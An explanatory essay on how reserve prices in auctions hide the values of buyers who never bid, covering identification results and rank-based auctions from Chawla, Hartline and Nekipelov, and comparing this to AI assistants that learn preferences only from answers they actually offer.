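# Learning human preferences from choices a system itself offers: the missing-bidder problem of optimal auctions and the price of solving it

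## Auctions, reserve prices and learning from choices

A reserve price is the lowest bid a seller in an auction will accept. Sellers set reserves to raise their revenue, but a reserve also limits what they can learn. If the reserve is 50, someone who would pay at most 45 has no reason to bid, so the seller's records contain no bids under 50, however many such people there are. The seller cannot tell from those records whether a reserve of 40 would have earned more. An AI assistant that learns from its users' choices can have a similar problem with kinds of answers it never offers. If it always writes a page, for example, users never get to accept or reject a two-line reply, so the record of their choices doesn't show whether they would have preferred one.

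### Why a seller turns buyers away

A buyer's value is the most that buyer would pay for the item. It is a private value if it depends only on the buyer's own tastes, so that learning what others would pay gives the buyer no reason to revise it. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, illustrates the distinction with a painting. How much a bidder enjoys looking at the painting is private, but whether it is an old master or a copy is not, because a low offer from a well-informed bidder gives the others reason to lower their own values.

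In a first-price auction, the highest bidder gets the item and pays what they bid. A buyer who bid their full value would gain nothing by winning, so buyers bid below their values, by an amount that depends on the competition they expect. Riley and Samuelson (1981), in *Optimal Auctions*, work through an example with two buyers, rescaled here so that values run from 0 to 100. Each buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, each buyer knows this about the other, and the item is worth nothing to the seller. With no reserve price, each buyer does best to bid half their value, so someone who would pay 80 bids 40. The seller sees only the bid of 40, but can infer the value of 80 if they trust this account of how people bid.

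Now the seller announces a reserve of 50. Buyers with values under 50 stay away, and a buyer with a value v of 50 or more bids v/2 + 1250/v. Someone who values the item at 50 therefore bids exactly 50. Someone who values it at 80 bids about 55.6, which is 15.6 more than before, even though they value the item no more than they did. The seller's expected revenue rises from 33.3 to 41.7, a gain of 25 percent. But there is a one in four chance that both values are below 50, in which case the seller keeps an item that is worth nothing to them and that either buyer would have paid something for.

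The benefit of a reserve price is easiest to see with a single buyer, a case Myerson also considers. If the buyer always got the item, they would bid almost nothing, so the seller has to be willing to refuse low bids. If the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a reserve of r leads to a sale with probability (100 − r)/100, so expected revenue is r(100 − r)/100. That is 24 at a reserve of 40, 25 at 50 and 24 at 60.

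With more buyers competition does some of the work, and one might expect the seller to need a reserve less. Riley and Samuelson show that the best reserve stays the same however many buyers there are. It satisfies

r = s + (1 − F(r)) / f(r)

where s is what the item is worth to the seller, F(r) is the share of buyers with values below r, and f(r) is the density of buyers at r, meaning how thickly their values cluster around that point. In the example s is 0 and the fraction works out to 100 − r, which gives r = 50. The fraction is positive whenever some buyers have values above r, so a seller out for revenue always sets the reserve above s and now and then refuses a sale that would have left both sides better off.

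They explain the intuition for this with a slightly different auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid and everyone therefore bids their full value. (With the same reserve, the two formats earn the same on average.) Suppose the seller with two buyers raises the reserve from 0 to 1. The seller loses a sale only if both values are under 1, which happens once in 10,000 auctions, and the loss is less than 1. In nearly 2 auctions out of 100, one value is under 1 and the other above it, so the winner now pays 1 instead of the lower bid. The gains are small but about 200 times as frequent as the losses.

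This result depends on two conditions. First, buyers must believe that the reserve is final. If they expect the seller to lower it when nobody bids, some will wait, and Riley and Samuelson show that the seller then earns less. Second, the seller must know F, the distribution of buyers' values. A reserve of 50 is right for values spread evenly from 0 to 100 but wrong for many other distributions, and a seller who does not know the distribution has little besides past bids to estimate it from.

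### How AI systems learn what people prefer

No one has a formula for a good answer, so developers of AI assistants estimate one from people's choices. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the developer uses their picks to fit a reward model, a network that scores an answer with a single number. Finally, the developer trains the language model to give answers that score higher.

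The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If option A scores 2 and option B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 people in 100 should pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference matters. Fitting infers scores from picks. If 75 people out of 100 pick A, the difference in scores that makes this outcome most probable is the logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Training a reward model does this for many pairs at once. Each pick adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and training reduces the total. With scores of 2 and 1, a person who picks A adds 0.31 and a person who picks B adds 1.31.

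A pick carries less information than a bid. The bid of 40 in the auction example made it possible to calculate an amount, 80, whereas a pick shows only which of the answers on the screen was preferred. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. It was preferred to the alternatives shown, but every answer shown may have been wrong.

The source of the picks matters because a developer who pays raters decides which answers they see. According to Lambert, most of the data behind the popular language models comes from professional workforces, which developers hire through specialist vendors. A small contract might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks. Developers usually show raters answers from the model in training or a close relative, because such data seems to work best, but they can show others. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues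 (2026) describe how Meta trains the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters there rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. Some alternatives come from a pool of models and some from rewriting instructions that experts designed, and raters can also rewrite a poor reply themselves. Both kinds of rewriting can introduce replies of a kind that the live product never gives.

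Data from a deployed product differs in this respect, since users react only to what the product shows them. Meta also collects such data. Nie and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up, leave a "love" reaction or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. The Bradley–Terry model built on raters' rankings remained the main source of reward. Of the user signals, only the thumbs-up and the continued conversation helped select training examples.

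Such signals can predict well even if they are noisy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for "love" reactions in a live chat product. Across ten versions of the chat model, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in love reactions that the company then measured in A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. This is strong evidence that the scores are predictive for the kinds of answers these versions gave, but much weaker evidence for kinds that none of them gave.

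The closest match to a reserve price is found in code editors. Cursor, a company that makes one, has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows the prediction only if the model's confidence is high enough. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company retrains it on the acceptances and rejections, releasing new versions to users several times a day. Cursor says most other providers rely on fixed datasets or paid labelers instead. Programmers never see predictions below the confidence threshold, so they cannot accept or reject them. Cursor does not compare the threshold to a reserve price, and its obvious purpose is to avoid bothering people with bad guesses.

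A high acceptance rate also does not prove that a product is offering the right things. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first tuned Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realized, thanks to feedback from developers, that this could favor many short, simple suggestions, which was not what developers needed. The acceptance rate alone probably would not have revealed the problem, because the short suggestions were doing well on it.

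### Where the question comes from

The auction half of the comparison comes from *Mechanism Design for Data Science* (Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov, 2014), which starts from the observation that data about people's behavior depends on the system that produced it. For example, the buyer with a value of 80 bids 40 under one set of rules and 55.6 under another. To predict what a new auction would earn, a seller must therefore work out the values behind the bids, which is much easier in some auctions than in others.

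Chawla and colleagues are concerned with a seller who is "continuously adapting an auction in a slowly changing world". A seller who knew the distribution of buyers' values once and for all could compute the reserve price and never look at the data again, but when values change, the missing bids are a real danger. In an invented example, one buyer arrives each day, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100. The seller asks 50, sells on half the days and takes in 25 a day on average. Over the years, the values that used to lie between 0 and 50 all move to between 40 and 50, while those above 50 stay the same. A price of 40 would now sell every day and bring in 40 a day. At 50, though, the seller still sells on half the days and averages 25, so the sales records don't show the change. Chawla and colleagues propose that the seller give up some revenue today in exchange for bids that would show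 it.

The problem came from industry as much as from theory. Hartline, who had worked at Microsoft Research, presented the idea there in a talk, *Mechanism Design and Economic Inference*, arguing in the abstract that "revenue optimization is at odds with good inference." The later paper *Mechanism Redesign* (Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov, 2017) credits its model and questions to a decade of discussions with companies' research and development teams, especially Microsoft's. Its main example is search advertising. A search engine can show up to four advertisements above its results, and whether it earns more by filling all four places or leaving some empty depends on what the advertisers for that search would pay. Hotels bidding on "best beaches" and computer makers bidding on "laptop reviews" form separate markets, each with its own best number of advertisements. Asking advertisers for a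 separate bid under every possible arrangement is impractical, so the search engine has to learn from the bids it receives under the current one.

Neither the 2014 paper nor its successor makes any claim about AI systems that learn preferences. In both papers, buyers have private values, bid money and respond as well as they can to the other bidders, and the seller wants revenue. An assistant usually holds an answer back because it expects the user to like something else better, and a programmer who presses Tab is not bidding against anyone. Applying the auction result to assistants therefore requires a step-by-step argument, and some of the steps may fail. The argument depends on what a system can learn about the options it does not offer from people's reactions to the ones it does, and on how much worse off those people would be if it had to offer some of the other options to find out.

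## What bids cannot reveal about people who never bid

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Suppose a seller wants to know what share of buyers would pay 0.5 for an item, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. The seller can post a price of 0.5 and count the sales. The estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points after 100 buyers and by about half a point after 10,000, so the share is identified and the seller only needs more data. If a quantity is not identified, more data of the same kind cannot determine it, because two or more answers will always fit the data equally well.

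Athey and Haile (2001) define this formally in *Identification of Standard Auction Models*. Roughly, an auction model is identified if no two different distributions of buyers' values could produce the same distribution of observable data. So to show that a quantity is not identified, it is enough to find two markets that differ in that quantity but produce the same records.

### Two markets with the same sales

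The earlier example of a market whose low values drift upward contains such a pair. World A is the market before the change, and world B is the market after it. Values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in A, while in B the lower half of them are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5. The table shows what the seller would earn at different prices from one buyer a day.

| Price | Buyers who accept, world A | Daily revenue, world A | Buyers who accept, world B | Daily revenue, world B |
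|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.49 | 51% | 0.25 | 55% | 0.27 |
| 0.40 | 60% | 0.24 | 100% | 0.40 |

At a price of 0.5, any sequence of sales and refusals is equally likely in worlds A and B, so no amount of sales records at that price can show which world the seller is in. The best price in A is 0.5, but in B a seller charging it earns 0.15 a day less than they could, a shortfall of more than a third.

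The records do let the seller rule out very low prices without trying them. Half the buyers pay 0.5, so at least half, and at most all, would pay any lower price. A price of 0.4 would therefore earn between 0.20 and 0.40 per buyer, and a price below 0.25 cannot beat the current 0.25 per buyer even if everyone buys. For prices between 0.25 and 0.5, the records don't show whether revenue would rise or fall.

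### Absent, counted and pooled buyers

A reserve price can remove some or all of an auction's bidders from the data. Qi (2025), in *Identification in Auctions with Truncated Transaction Prices*, gives an example of three auctions with two bidders each. The bids are 3 and 4 in the first auction, 2 and 3 in the second, and 1 and 2 in the third. A reserve of 2.5 removes one bid from the second auction and both from the third. (Qi ignores the possibility that the remaining bidders might change their bids.) If the records list only auctions that received a bid, the third auction is missing, and the second appears to have had only one interested bidder.

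Such data are truncated, meaning the absent bidders are not counted. If the seller also keeps a record of the failed auction and knows that two people considered bidding each time, the data are censored instead. The seller then knows that three of the six people would not pay 2.5, but not how far below 2.5 their values were.

Pooling means that people with different values take the same action. A reserve always pools the people it excludes, because they all stay away. People who take part can be pooled too. In worlds A and B, a buyer who would pay 0.6 and one who would pay 0.9 both pay the posted price, so their sales records look the same. Auctions distinguish such buyers better, because people with higher values bid more.

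### How to infer a value from a bid

A bid depends partly on the competition, which depends on the distribution of values that the seller wants to learn. According to *Empirical Models of Auctions* (Athey and Haile, 2006), early attempts to estimate this distribution assumed that it had a particular mathematical form. *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2000) showed that no such assumption was necessary. A bidder responds to other people's bids, which are in the data, so one can work out which value would have made each bid the best choice.

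Chawla and colleagues derive a convenient version of the formula. They rank all buyers from the lowest value to the highest and let q be a buyer's position in the ranking, so a buyer at q = 0.8 has a higher value than 80 percent of buyers. The buyer at position q has value v(q), bids b(q) and wins with probability x(q). As q increases, the bid rises at rate b′(q) and the probability of winning rises at rate x′(q).

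In a first-price auction, the buyer at position q could copy the bid of someone at another position, z. They would then win with probability x(z) and pay b(z) when they won, for an expected gain of

[v(q) − b(z)] x(z)

Moving z up slightly changes this gain at the rate

[v(q) − b(z)] x′(z) − b′(z) x(z)

The first term is the profit on additional wins. The second is the extra payment in auctions the buyer would have won anyway. If everyone is already bidding as well as they can, nobody gains by copying a neighbor, so the two terms must cancel at z = q. Rearranging gives

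v(q) = b(q) + x(q) b′(q) / x′(q)

The right-hand side can be computed without knowing the buyers' values. We get b and b′ from the bids, and x and x′ from the rules of the auction, at least in the auctions Chawla and colleagues study, where only the order of the bids matters. With two bidders, for example, the buyer at position q wins whenever the other buyer is lower in the line, so x(q) = q and x′(q) = 1.

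To check the formula, suppose there are two bidders with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each should bid half their value, so a seller who knows nothing about the values sees bids spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. Then b(q) = q/2 and b′(q) = 1/2, and the formula gives q/2 + q/2 = q, which is correct for evenly spread values. A bid of 0.4 is higher than 80 percent of bids, so the value behind it is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the same bids had come from auctions with three bidders, x(q) would be q² and x′(q) would be 2q, and a bid of 0.4 would point to a value of only 0.6, because buyers with more rivals have to bid closer to their values.

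Often the records contain only the final price of each auction. Athey and Haile's 2001 paper proves that even this is enough to recover the distribution of values in the simplest case, in which there is no reserve, the number of bidders is known, and bidders' private values are drawn independently from the same distribution. An ascending auction with two bidders, for example, ends when the price reaches the lower of their values. If the price is below 0.5 in 75 percent of auctions, both values are above 0.5 in the other 25 percent and, since the values are independent, half of all bidders must have values above 0.5. This calculation requires knowing the number of bidders, because the second-highest of 22 values will usually be much higher than the second-highest of 2.

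Inferring values from bids also depends heavily on the assumption that values are private. Athey and Haile show in their survey that bids alone cannot reveal whether values have a common part, as with the painting that might be a copy, because purely private values could have produced the same bids. A change in the number of bidders can distinguish the two cases. Winning against many rivals is a stronger sign that the buyer has overestimated a painting than winning against one, so buyers who learn from each other's judgments become more cautious as rivals are added, after allowing for the ordinary effects of competition, whereas purely private values do not depend on the number of rivals.

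### Where the formula breaks down

The formula divides by x′(q), the rate at which the probability of winning rises with a buyer's position. For buyers who value the item below the reserve price, this rate is zero because none of them can win at a price they would be willing to pay. They also submit no bids to put into the formula.

The rate is also zero under ironing, which means treating a range of bids alike. Chawla and colleagues describe reserves and ironing as the two main tools for raising an auction's revenue, and ironing does raise revenue in world B. In Myerson's theory, the seller's gain from serving a buyer with value v is that buyer's "virtual value", v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), with F and f as in the formula for the best reserve. The subtracted term accounts for the revenue lost because serving this buyer lets buyers with higher values pay less. In world B, a buyer with a value of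 0.49 has a virtual value of 0.38, while a buyer with a value of 0.51 has a virtual value of only 0.02, because buyers are five times as dense just below 0.5 as just above it.

The seller would therefore rather serve the buyer at 0.49 than the one at 0.51. No auction can do this, because the buyer at 0.51 could bid as if their value were 0.49, so the seller can at best give both the same chance. With several bidders in world B, the auction that maximizes revenue treats everyone with a value between about 0.44 and 0.64 alike and chooses among them at random. These buyers may as well all make the same bid, so b′ and x′ are both zero and the formula returns 0/0. The seller can count these buyers but cannot tell who would have paid 0.45 and who would have paid 0.6.

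Inferring values from bids becomes unreliable even before x′ reaches zero, because dividing by a very small number magnifies any error in the bids. Chawla and colleagues give an extreme example with 100 bidders who all have to pay what they bid, whether or not they win. A buyer with the median value wins only if the other 99 all have lower values, which has a probability of 2⁻⁹⁹. The buyer's best bid is practically zero, and it is hard to believe that anyone would adjust it precisely to such odds. The bids still identify the values in theory, but only because the theory assumes that everyone responds exactly to their chances, however small. In a first-price auction, the same buyer would bid slightly less than their value, and the inference would be much more credible.

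### What can be learned by counting

Athey and Haile show that when the number of potential bidders is the same in every auction, one can infer from the number who bid what share of buyers the reserve excludes. They say one cannot learn how values are distributed below the reserve without assuming a shape for the distribution. Chawla and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that no analysis of the bids could reveal anything about that distribution.

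Suppose there are always two potential bidders and the reserve price excludes a share α of buyers. Both stay away in α² of auctions, exactly one bids in 2α(1 − α), and both bid in (1 − α)². If α is 0.5, these shares are 25, 50 and 25 percent. A seller who records only the auctions that drew a bid will see one bidder in two thirds of them and two bidders in one third. Only α = 0.5 produces these proportions, so the seller can work out from the recorded bids how many people stayed away.

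A seller needs to know what share of buyers stayed away to interpret the bids that did arrive. Suppose the reserve is 0.5 and there are two potential bidders, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone who values the item at 0.8 bids about 0.556. That bid is higher than 60 percent of recorded bids, but the bidder's value is higher than that of 80 percent of all buyers, including those who stayed away. With the 80 percent figure, the formula for inferring values from bids gives the correct value of 0.8. An analyst who mistook the recorded bidders for the whole market would get about 0.65.

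Whether the excluded share can be recovered depends on the records and the type of auction. Qi works through the cases where the records include the sale price but not the losing bids. "Yes" in the following table means that the records identify both the excluded share and the distribution of values above the reserve.

| Potential bidders | Records | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|
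| Same number each time, known | Sale prices | No | Yes |
| Same number each time, known | Sale prices and number of failed auctions | Yes | Yes |
| Same number each time, unknown | Sale prices and number of bidders at each sale | Yes | Yes |
| Number varies, known | Sale prices | Yes | Yes |
| Number varies, unknown | Sale prices and number of bidders at each sale | Yes | No |

The first row differs between the two formats because a lone bidder in a second-price auction pays exactly the reserve, so the share of sales at that price shows how often everyone else stayed away. In a first-price auction, a lone bidder doesn't know they are alone and bids above the reserve like anybody else. Qi proves that any guess about the excluded share can then fit the winning bids, given suitable values.

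For the "no" in the last row, Qi constructs another pair of markets, both with a reserve of 0.5. The first always has two potential bidders, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The second has one potential bidder 40 percent of the time and two the rest of the time, with values spread evenly from 0.25 to 1. The reserve excludes half of the buyers in the first market and a third in the second. In both, two thirds of sales have a single bidder, and the bids look exactly the same. A count of failed auctions would distinguish the markets, because 25 percent fail in the first and 20 percent in the second. But a seller who can't tell which market they are in can still set the best reserve, because it is 0.5 in both.

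Researchers have found other ways of counting people who do not appear in the records. *Nonparametric Identification of First-Price Auction with Unobserved Competition* (2019) uses sudden drops in the density of winning bids. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there is no reserve price, the highest possible bid is 0.5 with two bidders and 0.67 with three. When the data mix both kinds of auction, winning bids become abruptly rarer above 0.5, and the size of the drop helps to show how common two-bidder auctions are. In *Identification and estimation of a bidding model for electronic auctions*, Hickman, Hubbard and Paarsch study online auctions where an analyst sees only a lower bound on the number of participants. They show that this bound is enough to identify how potential buyers arrive at the listings, and then the distribution of their values.

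None of this helps to tell world A from world B. Half the buyers have values below 0.5 in both, so even a perfect count leaves the seller where they started. (For an option that an AI system never shows, there may be nobody to count, since no user has had the chance to turn it down.)

### Filling the gap

A seller can fill the gap by assuming a shape for the distribution of values. If an auction's bids imply that values are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and half the buyers are missing, it seems natural to extend the even spread down to 0. The seller then concludes that they are in world A and that a reserve of 0.5 is right. If they are in world B, the data will never show the mistake. When the data identify a distribution, an assumed shape is a convenience, and more data can show that it fits poorly. Below the reserve there are no bids to test it against, so the conclusion is only as sound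 as the seller's reasons for choosing that shape.

Standard statistical methods for censored data rely on assumptions about why the data are missing. The best known is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. Suppose 20 of 100 patients die in the first year, 40 of the survivors then leave, and 10 of the remaining 40 die in the second year. The estimated chance of surviving both years is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. This estimate is reasonable if the patients who left were as healthy as those who stayed. In an auction with a reserve price, people stay away because they value the item below the reserve, so those who bid are not representative of those who don't.

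The method becomes useful again if someone can vary the reserve. Blum, Mansour and Morgenstern (2014), in *Learning Valuation Distributions from Partial Observation*, consider an observer who sees only who wins each auction but can insert bids of their own, which act as a reserve. By comparing how often each bidder wins at different reserves, the observer can estimate each bidder's distribution of bids, working down from the top in small steps until bids are so low that they almost never win. If one bidder always bids above 0.5 and another always below, the second never wins, so the observer learns only that the second bidder's bids are below 0.5, just as if a reserve of 0.5 had excluded them.

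Blum and colleagues also show how identification relates to the amount of data near this limit. Let γ be the probability that the winning bid is at or below the lowest price the observer wants to learn about. The number of auctions their method needs to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly with the tenth power of 1/γ, so halving γ multiplies it by about a thousand. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a better method might need far fewer auctions. But any method needs more auctions as γ falls, because the events it relies on become rarer.

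Changes in the number of rivals can also bring absent people into the data, but only in some auctions. Qi compares reserves with entry costs, such as the expense of preparing a bid. Suppose entry costs 0.16, there is no reserve and values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The buyer who is just willing to enter expects to win only if nobody else enters, and then gets the item for nothing. With two potential bidders, this buyer's value is 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. With three, it is about 0.54. Auctions with fewer potential bidders therefore contain bids from people who would have stayed away from larger ones. With a reserve of 0.5 instead of an entry cost, the cutoff is 0.5 however many rivals there are. Changes in the number of rivals can then help reveal what share of people is excluded, as in Qi's table, but not their values.

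Either kind of change helps only if it is unrelated to buyers' values. If a seller lowers the reserve only for damaged goods, the new bids show what people would pay for damaged goods. Athey and Haile mention field experiments and rules that limit participation as sources of cleaner variation in the number of bidders.

A seller can use bids from an auction with a low reserve to judge a higher one, but not the reverse. Athey and Haile's survey describes Haile and Tamer's study of timber auctions, which concluded that the actual reserves were probably well below the best level but that raising them would add little revenue. Had the reserves been too high, Haile and Tamer could not have estimated from the bids how much revenue lowering them would add.

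In the two-worlds example, the seller could quickly find out which world is the real one by asking a price of 0.4 for a while, though the answer would hold only until values changed again. A single refusal would rule out world B, and ten sales in a row would have a probability of only 0.6 percent in world A. The test would cost 0.01 a day in expected revenue in world A.

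## Giving up revenue to keep bids informative

A seller who cuts the price temporarily learns what buyers will pay only during the cut. To notice later changes, the seller needs low bids to keep arriving, and the simplest way to get them is to have no reserve price. Suppose two buyers compete in every first-price auction, with values as in world A (spread evenly from 0 to 1) or world B (the lower half squeezed between 0.4 and 0.5). With a reserve of 0.5, the bids look the same in both worlds and the seller earns 0.417 per auction. Without a reserve, 80 percent of bids in world A are below 0.4 and none are in world B, so a few auctions are enough to tell the worlds apart. Removing the reserve lowers the seller's revenue by 20 percent in world A, to 0.333, and raises it by 20 percent in world B, to 0.5.

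Chawla and colleagues look for auctions that keep bids informative and still earn well. They do not rely on second-price auctions, where buyers should in theory bid their values. They note that sellers rarely use these auctions and that buyers may have reasons, such as privacy, not to bid truthfully even in them. A reserve price would also hide low values in a second-price auction.

### Ranks instead of prices

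The sellers offer several places of different quality, like the advertising slots on a search page. Each place has a weight, the probability that its holder gets what they are bidding for, such as a click on an advertisement. In a rank-based auction, what a bidder receives depends only on the order of the bids, not on their size. The highest bidder gets the best place, the next bidder the second best, and so on.

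The seller may change this in two ways. They can discard the lower places, so that nobody below a certain rank gets anything, or average neighboring places, for example by randomly assigning the bidders ranked second to fourth to places two to four. These methods correspond to a reserve price and ironing, but they are based on bidders' ranks instead of their values.

The difference matters because bidders do not know their rank in advance. Someone with a value of 0.2 has no reason to bid if the reserve is 0.5. If the seller instead serves the top two of four bidders, and values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the same person wins whenever at most one of the other three has a higher value, which happens about 10 percent of the time. They then have a reason to bid, and to bid slightly more than someone with a value of 0.19 would. Averaging by rank also preserves this incentive, as long as the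 seller does not treat all ranks alike.

Rank-based auctions are also easier to analyze. Chawla and colleagues consider only formats in which either the winners or all bidders pay their bids. Both formats have only one equilibrium, and bids in it are in the same order as values, so the formula for inferring values can take x(q) from the auction's rules alone.

### A few revenues instead of a whole distribution

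In one example, a search page has four ad slots that yield 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 clicks, and four advertisers whose values per click are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Clicks fall by 0.25 from each slot to the next, and from the last slot to none. Each bidder can therefore expect as many clicks as if the seller drew a number k from 1 to 4, each with probability 0.25, and sold one click to each of the top k bidders. By a result of Myerson's, auctions that give bidders the same expected clicks at every value earn the same on average, so the page's average revenue is the average of what these four simpler auctions would earn.

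The simpler auctions earn 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The last earns nothing because everybody wins, so nobody needs to compete. Filling all four places brings in the average of these, 0.5. If the seller discards the bottom two places, this is equivalent to selling one click a quarter of the time and two clicks the rest of the time, which brings in 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.75. No rank-based auction does better here. The best auction of any kind has a reserve price of 0.5 and earns 0.875.

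To find the best rank-based auction, the seller needed only those four numbers. Chawla and colleagues call them multi-unit revenues. With n bidders there are n of them, and the revenue of any rank-based auction is

R = Σ (w_k − w_{k+1}) R_k

where w_k is the weight of place k, w_{n+1} is 0, and R_k is the revenue from selling to the top k bidders. The seller discards places that would lower this sum. If the revenues R_k rise, dip and rise again as k increases, the seller averages places across the dip.

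The multi-unit revenues are also easier to estimate than the distribution of values. The error in an estimated multi-unit revenue shrinks with the square root of the number of bids, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many bids. Inferring values requires estimating the density of bids at each point, and the error in that estimate can shrink as slowly as with the cube root, so the same reduction can take up to 1,000 times as many bids.

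The square root is possible because the calculation never has to infer anyone's value. It is simplest in an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays their bid and the value at position q is b′(q)/x′(q). The revenue per bidder from selling to the top k is the average over q of (1 − q) v(q) x_k′(q), where x_k(q) is the chance of winning in that auction. Substituting for v(q) gives the average of Z(q) b′(q), with

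Z(q) = (1 − q) x_k′(q) / x′(q)

The rules of the two auctions determine Z exactly. Integration by parts turns the average into a weighted sum of the bids, so the seller can sort the bids, apply the known weights and add the results.

For example, suppose a seller has been selling two items to three bidders in an all-pay auction and wants to know what selling only one would earn. Here Z(q) = q, and the one-item revenue per bidder is the highest bid in a large sample minus the average bid. If values are evenly spread, bids run up to 1/3 and average 1/6, so selling one item would earn 1/6 per bidder, or 0.5 in total, the same as selling two. If every bidder's value were close to 1, bids would run up to 1 and average 2/3, so selling one item would earn 1 in total, while selling two would earn 2.

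### What the best rank-based auction earns

Chawla and colleagues prove that the best rank-based auction earns at least half as much as the best auction of any kind if the distribution of values is regular. A distribution is regular if a buyer's virtual value always rises with their value. World A satisfies this condition, but World B does not because its virtual values drop sharply at 0.5.

The proof uses a theorem by Bulow and Klemperer, which implies that, for regular distributions, adding a bidder raises the revenue from selling a single item at least as much as setting the best reserve price does. With two bidders, an auction without a reserve therefore earns at least as much as the best price offered to one buyer (0.333 against 0.25 in world A). The best auction for two bidders earns at most twice as much as the best price for one, so an auction without a reserve earns at least half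 of the maximum. The argument for more places is similar, except that the seller may have to discard some of them. Half is a worst case; the share was 80 percent in the two-bidder example and 86 percent for the search page.

For other distributions, the guarantee falls to a quarter, and the comparison is only with auctions that set no reserve and do no ironing among the highest 1/n of values. Without that restriction, there would be no guarantee. Suppose there are ten bidders, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to pay 10,000 and would otherwise pay 1. A reserve of 10,000 brings in almost 100 per auction on average. Without the reserve, a lone rich bidder only has to beat people who would pay 1, so the seller averages about 1.5. No rule based on ranks can fix this, because the top-ranked bidder would usually pay only 1.

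### Making every place better than the next

In the search-page example, the best rank-based auction shows two advertisements and gives nothing to the bidders ranked third and fourth. Bidders with low values have only a weak reason to bid, because their chances improve slowly as they move up. If the market changes and showing three advertisements becomes better than showing two, the bids most relevant to that decision are the ones that respond least.

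Chawla and colleagues therefore require every place to be better than the next by at least a small amount. On the search page, the seller could show a third advertisement in one of every 15 searches. The weights become 1, 0.75, 0.033 and 0, and revenue falls from 0.75 to 0.743, a loss of less than 1 percent.

In general, the seller finds the best auction of this kind by first setting aside enough weight to make the required steps. They then optimize what is left, averaging any places that are no longer in decreasing order, and add the steps back. An easier method is to mix two auctions. With probability 1 − ε the seller runs the best rank-based auction, and with probability ε one that spreads its weight equally over all the multi-unit auctions. The seller keeps at least a share 1 − ε of the best rank-based revenue because the second auction never loses money. With N bids from the all-pay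 version, the 2014 paper bounds the typical error in each multi-unit revenue, measured per bidder, by

√(2/N) × (n/ε) × the steepest slope of x(q)

The factor n/ε comes from dividing by x′(q). Even where the best auction hardly responds to a higher bid, the mixture responds at least ε/n times as strongly as the auction the seller wants to learn about. Z is therefore at most n/ε, but errors can still be large when ε is small. If the seller reduces ε from 0.1 to 0.001, the bound grows a hundredfold, and they need 10,000 times as many bids to offset the increase.

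### Why a rare experiment can be informative

Three years later, in *Mechanism Redesign*, Chawla and colleagues replaced n/ε with a logarithm. Their new bound on the average error for any rank-based auction is

80 n log(n/ε) / √N

They compare this with an ideal A/B test, in which bidders would submit separate bids for the current auction A and the new auction B. If the seller ran B with probability ε, only εN of the N bids would be for B, and the error would be proportional to 1/√(εN). The following table shows how the error changes under each formula when ε falls from 0.1 to 0.001 in auctions with ten bidders.

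| Formula | Error grows by a factor of | Bids needed to offset this |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 bound | 100 | 10,000 times as many |
| Ideal A/B test | 10 | 100 times as many |
| 2017 bound | 2 | 4 times as many |

The improvement over the ideal test is possible because buyers bid before the seller picks A or B at random. Each buyer has to choose one bid with both auctions in mind, so every bid carries some information about B, even if the seller then runs A. In an ideal test, the bids made for A are not used in the estimate for B.

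The 2014 proof combined the largest possible weight with the largest possible error in the bids, but the two do not occur in the same place. Weights are large where x′(q) is small, where the auction hardly rewards a higher bid. Bidders there have little reason to bid differently from one another, so their bids lie close together and the seller can estimate them very accurately. The newer proof takes this into account and improves the bound, so that the error depends on the logarithm of the largest weight instead of the weight itself.

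A seller in this model can estimate the revenue of B without ever running it. For ε = 0, the bound is 16 n² log(N) / √N, which also goes to zero as the number of bids grows. Mixing makes the estimates more precise, but the seller could collect more bids instead. Collecting more bids would not help a seller with a reserve price.

The same extra auction works for estimating any rank-based alternative. In what Chawla and colleagues call the uniform-stair auction, the chance of winning falls in equal steps from certainty for the highest bidder to zero for the lowest. Someone with a higher value than 30 percent of buyers wins 30 percent of the time, and someone at 31 percent wins 31 percent. The chance of winning rises at the same rate across all buyers, so the auction leaves no group's bids bunched together.

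Sellers have to use the right calculation to estimate each auction's revenue from the mixture's bids. *A/B Testing of Auctions* (2016), an earlier paper by the same team, warns against simply rerunning A and B on those bids. Suppose two bidders with evenly spread values face a 50–50 mixture of selling one item and selling two, and winners pay their bids. Rerunning the auctions gives revenue of 0.14 for one item and 0.19 for two. The true figures are 0.33 and 0. The two-item auction raises nothing because two bidders who know there are two items will bid nothing.

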